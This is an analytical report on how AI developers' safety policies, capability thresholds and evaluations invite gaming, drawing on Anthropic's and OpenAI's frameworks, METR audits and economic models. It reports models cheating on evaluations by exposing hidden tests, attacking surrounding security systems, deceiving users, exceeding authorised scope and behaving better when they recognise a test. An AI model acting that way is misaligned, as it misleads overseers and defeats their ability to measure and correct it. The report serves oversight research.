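Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an interview in which an executive gave part of the reason, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

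Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises a delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It remains free to pause in other situations.

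Commentators disagree about whether this was a broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions. He calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Both can be right, since a company can keep the right to change a promise and still encourage people to rely on it.

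California's SB 53 does not necessarily make Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy enforceable either. Anthropic keeps separate documents for its obligations under the law, so breaching the policy would not automatically breach the framework the law covers.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a report on the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and a body of trustees receive the report, but their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that competitors pose anyway.

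Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model covered by the report crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge that conclusion for themselves. If Anthropic concludes that no covered model crosses the threshold, review is not compulsory, though the trustees can ask for one at any time.

The threshold leaves a lot to judgment. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation is plausibly a substantial cause of an actual or expected doubling in the speed of AI progress. Doubling means that two years of normal progress happen in one. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of a model by 9 each year, doubled progress multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

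METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026 and estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). That range includes values below and above the threshold, so the scores alone could not show whether it had been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had determined, based on what it expected from future models, that the threshold was met (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

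For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to staff and private data, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a wider pattern in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information.

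Regulators might one day make these decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes mandatory testing and other legal requirements for the most advanced models. Under his proposal, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. That would be closer to Anthropic's old pledge than to its present policy, but it would bind every developer the law covered.

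Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* in The Straits Times. Such a wait applies regardless of test results, so developers have no reason to run weak tests to avoid it.

### Duties that depend on safety results or incidents

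A safety result usually becomes relevant after a capability result. For example, once OpenAI has classed a model as High, it must show that the safeguards are good enough before releasing the model. A good safety result removes a restriction, just as a good rating brought an English hospital lighter inspection.

A required level of safety can backfire if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in 4 units of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each then adds 1 unit, because any more would cost it more than the extra revenue it receives, so the final product has a safety level of 2.

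Now suppose a regulator requires the second company's product to reach a safety level of 1.8, which is below its current level. The first company can now contribute nothing to safety and leave the second to meet the requirement alone. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, while the first company's profit rises from 3 to 3.6. The second company earns 3.6 and spends 3.24, so it still makes a small profit.

The example fixes the revenue split, but in the full model the companies bargain over it. Laufer and colleagues find the same problem across a wide range of settings, and that suitable standards for both companies can avoid it. Their result concerns incentives in a model, and nobody has yet shown how large the effect is among real AI companies.

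The duty to report incidents does not depend on evaluation results. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit will be 72 hours. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

California's definition of a reportable incident includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke it. That exception is sensible, because otherwise every good test for deception could produce a reportable incident, and companies would have a reason to stop running such tests. Outside tests, a developer can report only what it notices, so one that monitors its models less will tend to have fewer incidents to report.

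### What follows from a low place on a scorecard

Several groups also publish scores for AI developers. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted each best practice in the group would have scored 54, so impossible standards alone do not explain the low scores.

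These scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that written commitments may differ from practice. A company could therefore raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing how it tests its models. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, has 33 indicators and covers more than companies' frameworks.

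None of the laws in the table penalizes a low rank, so any pressure has to come from reputation. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Amodei, for example, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is plausible, but he is describing the success of his own company's strategy, and his example concerns praise for a good practice, which may affect companies differently from shame over a low overall score.

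The scorecards are public and easy to read, like England's star ratings for hospitals. But a hospital's chief executive could lose their job over a zero-star rating, and the scorecards' publishers have no power to dismiss the head of an AI company.

The scorecards and California's SB 53 may also give companies conflicting incentives. A company gets a better score for a specific promise, but it can be fined for breaking one. Phrases such as "may consider" are safer, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already used such language about major steps like pausing development. SB 53 did not cause this, since the companies did it before the law took effect, but it gives them a reason to continue.

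### Why safety tests and capability tests are open to opposite kinds of gaming

When a high safety score brings a reward, such as permission to release a model, the developer can make the model safer or, like a school teaching to the test, just train it to do well on the evaluation. Suppose an evaluator uses 500 known tricks to try to get dangerous instructions out of a model. A developer that trains the model to refuse those 500 may get an excellent score, even though the model still gives dangerous instructions when someone uses a new trick.

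When a high capability score triggers duties, the developer benefits from a low one. This gives it a reason to test weakly, late or not at all, though not to teach the model the dangerous skill. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, for example by letting it reason step by step, giving it software tools or allowing it several attempts.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 per cent of attempts, and a threshold lies at 50 per cent. With one attempt per task, the model scores 20 per cent and stays well below the line. If it gets ten independent attempts and the evaluator counts the best one, its chance of success is

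1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

The model now scores 89 per cent and crosses the threshold. Both scores are accurate, but if a determined criminal can recognise a successful attempt, the second is a better guide to what he could get from the model, because he can also keep trying.

Weak elicitation can be unintentional. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late, partly to improve elicitation. It judged the risk to be small.

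An overseer has to check for inflated safety scores and understated capability scores in different ways. An inflated safety score should fall when someone tries unfamiliar attacks on the model, much as scores in the school district Koretz studied fell on a different test. An understated capability score should rise when someone with more time, skill or tools tries again. The second check is harder to finish because, if the score doesn't rise, the new evaluator may not have tried hard enough either.

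### When it pays not to know

The surest way for a developer to avoid a bad capability result is not to run the test. Choosing not to find something out because knowing it would create a duty or another burden is called strategic ignorance. Economists studied it in the sale of ordinary products long before AI companies had capability thresholds.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40 to buyers, and the seller can find out which with a cheap test. If the law makes sellers disclose every result, buyers can assume that a silent seller has not tested, and they will pay the average, 70. Testing would also bring in 70 on average, so the seller skips the test to save its cost.

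If disclosure is voluntary, buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has no test result or is hiding a bad one. They will suspect a bad result and pay only 40. The seller then does better to test and disclose a good result. In this example, removing the duty to disclose leads to more testing and leaves buyers better informed.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell examine the same trade-off for products that may cause harm. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what companies already know, but companies learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold unfavorable findings. Either rule may be better overall. The difference between them disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless.

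A capability threshold can discourage testing even if nobody has to publish the result. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a model is over the line. If a test shows that it is, the developer must take on duties that cost 100. Knowing about a real hazard also saves the developer 60, because it can fix the problem before it leads to lawsuits or an expensive recall. The test costs 5, so testing is worth

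0.3 × (60 − 100) − 5 = −17

The developer is better off not testing. Making the test free would not change this, because testing would still be worth −12. Testing would be worthwhile only if the duties cost less than about 43 or knowing about the hazard saved more than about 117.

The public may want the test anyway. Suppose that finding the hazard would also spare other people 500 in harm. The test is then worth 0.3 × (560 − 100) − 5, or 133, to everyone together. If the developer had to pay for that harm whether or not it had known of the hazard, the test would be worth the same 133 to the developer, and it would run the test. Such liability works less well for a catastrophe, because the damage might be far more than the company could pay.

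Another option is to reverse the rule, so that the duties apply unless a test clears the model. Not testing then costs the developer 100:

| What the developer does | Value if duties begin when a test finds danger | Value if duties apply until a test clears the model |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | −100 |
| Accurate test | −17 | −17 |
| Test that misses half of dangerous models | −11 | −11 |
| Test that misses all dangerous models | −5 | −5 |

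Under the reversed rule, an accurate test saves the developer 83 compared with not testing, but a useless test saves it another 12. The table assumes that every test costs 5, so the temptation to use a weak test would be greater if weak tests were cheaper. Reversing the rule therefore solves the problem of missing tests but makes it more important that somebody checks their quality.

The original rule also has a loophole. If duties follow only from an official evaluation, the developer can test the model informally and keep no record of the result. The developer still saves 60 if it finds a hazard, so the informal test is worth 0.3 × 60 − 5 = 13 to it, more than either an official test or no test.

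Anthropic took a different approach when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals if that model crossed a threshold for AI research, and Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed. It committed to write a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had reached the threshold. A weak test of dangerous abilities would not have exempted Anthropic from writing the report. To avoid writing it, Anthropic would have had to understate the general abilities it advertises to customers.

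## Whether AI developers and their models would respond in the same way

The case for expecting AI developers to behave as hospitals and schools did has four premises:

1. Evaluations cover only part of the risk.
2. The consequences of a result matter to the developer.
3. Changing the result is cheaper than changing the risk.
4. Overseers cannot tell which of the two has changed.

If all four are true, a developer has a reason and an opportunity to game its evaluations. It still might not, since some organisations disclose their failures voluntarily, as St George's did when it suspended its transplants.

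### What evaluations leave out

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks of advanced AI into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is useful for assessing deliberate misuse but nearly useless for assessing social effects.

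They also argue that testing models in isolation misses risks that come from how a company works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A check just before release would have come too late, because the harm came from running the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discusses the lessons from the incident.

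### A public ranking and its private entries

The clearest evidence on the second premise is about prestige. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that companies and journalists follow closely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model, and that the website let them withhold every score except the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

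Choosing the best of many versions raises the score partly through luck. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and random error gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The best copy will on average score about 15 points above the model's true level. If the versions differ, the company also learns which one voters prefer. That version may be a real improvement, or it may just be the best suited to this website.

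The researchers tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputes how much this matters. It points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It estimates the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the gain to disappear as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such scores, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6 per cent of contests. LMArena also says any company may test several versions, within the limits of its system.

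The critics' larger estimates are less certain. They come from a simulation, and the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. But even a small gain can be worth having when models have similar scores, and LMArena does not deny that companies test many versions and publish one. The blogger Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply ignored the main problem, that the rules gave companies an incentive to game the ranking.

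Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on data from the website helps. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. This is the usual pattern of teaching to the measure. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not be the same size with human voters.

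No obligations depended on these scores. The companies wanted high scores, whereas a developer facing a capability threshold may want a low one. Selecting among results works equally well for getting a low score, because the worst of ten identical copies would score about 15 points too low.

### Coding tests that stopped measuring coding

A score can also stop tracking ability without anyone deciding to game it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which a model has to fix a fault and pass hidden tests. OpenAI published it in 2024, abandoned it in February 2026, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

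Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests, for example, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. A model that solved every problem in the full set except those 82 would score 83.6 per cent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 per cent.

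Some models could pass despite the flaws because they had seen the answers. The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on huge amounts of public code. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's later release notes.

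OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that top score must have come from them. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

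A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the two audits roughly agree. OpenAI's criticism is also more credible because it had created one of the tests it criticised and recommended the other.

OpenAI uses results like these in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. A test could delay safeguards by rejecting correct answers, which makes a model look less capable than it is, or trigger them too early if the model has memorised the answers and so looks more capable. Both errors affected the same benchmark, and its final score does not show which was larger.

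### Gaming to avoid a duty

There is much less evidence that developers weaken tests to escape duties. In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed shortcomings that included weak elicitation and late testing, but these do not show that it was trying to avoid a duty.

The third premise is nevertheless plausible for capability tests, because doing less elicitation saves money, whereas removing a dangerous ability from a model is difficult and may make it worse at other things. The comparison is closer for safety tests. In OpenAI's own test, which tries to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more reliably, but only tests with unfamiliar attacks can show how much of the improvement is general.

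Deliberate weakening would also be hard to see from outside. In China, manipulation of death counts was detectable because provinces' reported totals clustered just below a numerical ceiling. Many capability thresholds have no such number. One of OpenAI's two tests for "Critical" cyber ability is whether a model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" using previously unknown flaws. A company that wanted to avoid this label could set a high bar for what counts as "many" or "hardened", and the scores would not show it. The lack of proven cases is therefore only weak evidence that developers behave well.

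Better evidence would come from an outside tester who got much higher performance from the same model. The developer's records would then show whether its staff knew of the tester's methods and chose not to use them.

### OpenAI reports a costly result

OpenAI's decisions about Astra are the best evidence that a developer might respond differently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

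On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, its first model to do so. Experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

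A company that always understated dangerous abilities would not have given Astra this rating. But the rating did not block the release. OpenAI also decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and it released the model two days after the announcement (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The rating may even have helped to sell the model, because customers could take it as a sign that Astra was exceptionally capable, whereas a hospital gained no such benefit from zero stars.

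The second decision came on 28 September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The poor result was on safety rather than capability, and OpenAI had set the bar itself. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

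### Why OpenAI might have held back

Reputation is one likely reason for OpenAI's caution. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model had gained access to an Australian health database, and the company was under heavy scrutiny. Another public failure would have been unusually damaging. If this was the main reason, OpenAI will probably become less cautious once attention fades.

Liability may also have mattered, because an AI agent that uses outside tools without permission could damage a customer's systems and leave OpenAI to pay for it. In published remarks, Jain discussed the model's conduct and did not mention legal risk, but a company would have little reason to advertise that concern.

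OpenAI may also have expected the problems to come out anyway. Customers would soon have noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra misdescribed its work. In August, OpenAI had promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test the abilities of the earlier Astra model. A weak test does little for a developer if somebody else will run a stronger one a few weeks later. If this explanation is right, developers will be least reliable about models and risks that no outsider is likely to examine.

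OpenAI also had a commercial reason to skip GPT-6.1 Astra, because an assistant that misreports what it has done is a worse product. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less by skipping the next version than it would have by withholding its only advanced model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company will keep refining the underlying model for possible use in later versions.

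These reasons all support the same two decisions, so the decisions cannot show which reason mattered most. Decisions about models that a company uses only internally would be more informative, because customers never see them and outsiders seldom do. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra in August, but only weeks after the Hugging Face attack showed that an internal accident could become public.

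The two cases show that a developer can report results that go against its own interests, but not how often developers fail to do so, because a company that underrates a dangerous model looks the same to outsiders as a company with a safe model.

### Whether an overseer could tell

The fourth premise is partly true. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit of an AI company could provide. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible and that the best current audits reach only the lowest.

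METR (2026) had more access than most outside testers when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its usual restrictions and the model's raw written reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. It also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

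A second examiner can reach a very different result. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

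The two results are compatible because the tests put the models in different situations, and nothing suggests that OpenAI picked a flattering one. But Astra behaved well in only one of the tests, and an overseer who saw only OpenAI's result would have drawn too favourable a conclusion.

Jacob and Levitt could compare tens of thousands of classrooms to find the suspicious ones. An overseer can't do that with advanced AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and they release only a few major models a year. But with so few companies, a government could afford to place inspectors in each one, which no government could do in every classroom.

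Developers who write their own thresholds can also avoid duties by changing the thresholds, which is easier than gaming a test. If hospitals had been able to raise a four-hour limit to five hours, they would have had less reason to keep patients in ambulances. An overseer therefore has to check for changes to the thresholds as well as whether the tests were honest.

### Tests that go out of date

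Schools in Texas could prepare for much the same test year after year, whereas AI tests often last only months. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, so the test could no longer measure how much further its abilities went. OpenAI was also worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

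Tests of a model's conduct also become outdated. OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra describes how the company tested the model. On 22 September, less than three weeks after the model's release, OpenAI noted in the card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as people intend.

When tests are replaced quickly, developers have less time to learn the patterns in any one test. Trends also become hard to follow, because this year's score may come from a different test from last year's. The developer often writes the replacement, which gives it a new opportunity to make the test easier, intentionally or not.

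### A model that cheats in its own evaluation

AI models can behave differently in a test without anyone having programmed that response. Pupils and patients can also respond to a test, but Volkswagen's diesel engines did so only because the company's engineers had written software for the purpose.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can affect a result. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer, and in others it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

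METR then had to decide how to count those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

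METR considers none of the three figures robust. If a law had imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, those duties would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under the second and third methods but not under the first. METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, but it based that conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress.

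A simple explanation for the cheating is that developers train models to pass tests, and some models learn that a shortcut is enough. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The cheating does not show that the model was acting to help OpenAI avoid duties. Successful cheating could even trigger duties sooner, because it makes a model look more capable.

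METR was somewhat reassured because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI had shared incidents that its monitoring caught. METR thinks worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would be more worried by a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

### When a model recognises a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was in and showed substantial awareness of its situation. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work.

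Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5 per cent of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 20 per cent of all others. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 12.5 per cent. If a later version behaves the same way but recognises 90 per cent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 6.5 per cent. The developer could then report in good faith that misconduct had fallen by nearly half, although the model would still break its instructions in 20 per cent of ordinary tasks.

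This pattern is hard to confirm in real models. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from six families more than 1,000 invented situations in which a model might deceive people, exploit a badly designed reward or manipulate a safety test. They wrote the situations to resemble real work, avoided words such as "test" or "benchmark", and judged both the models' answers and their written reasoning.

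The share of risky responses ranged from 14.45 per cent for the best model to 72.72 per cent for the worst. Newer models did much better than older ones from the same families. The researchers suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise evaluations and adapt to them. But better training would also lower the share of risky responses, and comparing generations does not distinguish between the two explanations. To do that, researchers would need to know how the same models behave in real use, or change only the clues that a situation is a test and see whether the models' behaviour changes.

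Test awareness strengthens the fourth premise, because it can mislead even a developer that is not trying to game the evaluations. The developer also oversees its model, and may be no better able than a regulator to tell whether the model behaves well in general or only when it is being tested.

### Reward hacking as an economic problem

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to the relationship between a developer and its AI system. Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score by exploiting gaps in how people evaluate it. Here the AI system is the agent and the developer is the principal, so the results do not directly describe a company facing a regulator.

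The system's work has several kinds of quality, such as accuracy, clarity and caution, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system has a fixed amount of effort to divide. If w is what one kind of quality is really worth and r is how heavily the evaluation rewards it, the system acts as if that quality were worth:

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)w if it does not

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, and not the designer's real priorities, drives the system's behaviour.

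Suppose there are two kinds of quality, each with a true worth of 1, and the evaluation covers only the first and rewards it at 1. If λ is 0.5, the system treats the first as worth 1 and the second as worth 0.5. If it has one unit of effort to divide, and each kind of quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, the system does best by putting 80 per cent into the first and the rest into the second. This gives a total quality of 1.34, which is worse for the designer than the 1.41 an even split would give.

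Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, such a system never gives an unmeasured kind of quality more than the ideal amount of effort, and that its overall work falls short of the ideal. They acknowledge that the first result is an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's. Their own contribution builds on the fact that designers can often inspect the scoring system they train a model with. Designers could therefore calculate in advance which kinds of quality the model is likely to neglect, which nobody could do for a hospital.

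They also consider what happens when a system can use more tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool can go wrong by itself, and so can each pair of tools that work together. With T tools, if every pair can interact, there are at least this many things to check:

T + T(T − 1)/2

This gives 55 checks for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. If the designer has the budget for five checks per tool, the evaluation covers 91 per cent of the checks for 10 tools but only 10 per cent for 100. As the number of tools increases, coverage approaches zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of that number.

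These proofs are little help in judging whether evaluation is worthwhile. The system always uses its whole budget of effort, so a reward can only move effort around, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it can also make the agent work harder. Without any rewards, the system in these proofs would divide its effort perfectly, because its remaining priorities match the designer's. This model therefore includes the harm from narrowing but leaves out the main benefit an overseer hopes to get from a target.

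The paper's two most dramatic claims are conjectures. One is that, above some level of ability, a system will put effort into weakening the evaluation as well as working around it. The other is that the designer may then be worse off with a more capable system. Wang and Huang offer a partial argument for both but say they have not proved either, and the paper has no experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to expose hidden tests are a reason to take the question seriously, but they do not show that such a threshold exists.

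### Has testing narrowed safety work?

American schools gave science more time once it became a tested subject. AI companies might similarly move safety staff towards the few dangers that have capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for only three kinds of danger, which leaves out most of the social harms on Brundage and colleagues' list. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol also focused more on what the model could do than on how it was inclined to behave. METR's stated reason was that limited ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control.

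OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of dishonesty and a tendency to exceed instructions. Neither is among the three dangers with capability thresholds, so the decision is evidence against severe narrowing at OpenAI. Incidents can also redirect work. OpenAI built its test of whether models attack the security systems around them after its agents had actually done so.

To measure narrowing, researchers would need to know how many people and how much computing power each company devotes to each kind of risk before and after it adopts thresholds. They could then check whether work on a risk grows when a company sets a threshold for it and shrinks when the company removes that threshold. Comparing companies that set thresholds for different risks would help rule out other causes, such as a general increase in concern about cyberattacks.

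Looking only at shares of staff could be misleading. Suppose a company has 40 safety staff, half of them working on dangers with thresholds, and expands to 100 staff with 70 on those dangers. The share working on everything else falls from 50 to 30 per cent, but their number rises from 20 to 30. The thresholds may have attracted new money without taking anyone from other work. If the company had stayed at 40 staff and moved ten of them to dangers with thresholds, the number working on other risks would have halved.

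Researchers would also need a measure of harm that the company does not use to judge itself, such as independent records of how often its chatbot encourages self-harm. If those harms rose as staff moved away from preventing them, the company's narrower focus would have done real damage. That focus might still have been justified if the extra work made a pandemic or a major cyberattack less likely.

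## Designs that limit gaming, and their costs

No design counters every form of gaming. Re-measuring a factory's emissions, for example, can expose false readings but not harm from a pollutant the rules don't cover. Most remedies also have drawbacks, such as expense, a need for secrecy, less legal certainty or less of the pressure that made the target work.

### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

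The evidence for independent checking is unusually good because researchers tested it in a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's heavily polluting plants have had to hire a private firm to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. On paper, a plant that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity, and an auditor that submits false readings can lose its certification.

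But each plant chose its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper audit would have cost at most of them. Many auditors were probably filling in results without taking the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit, and randomly chose half for a new arrangement:

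- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
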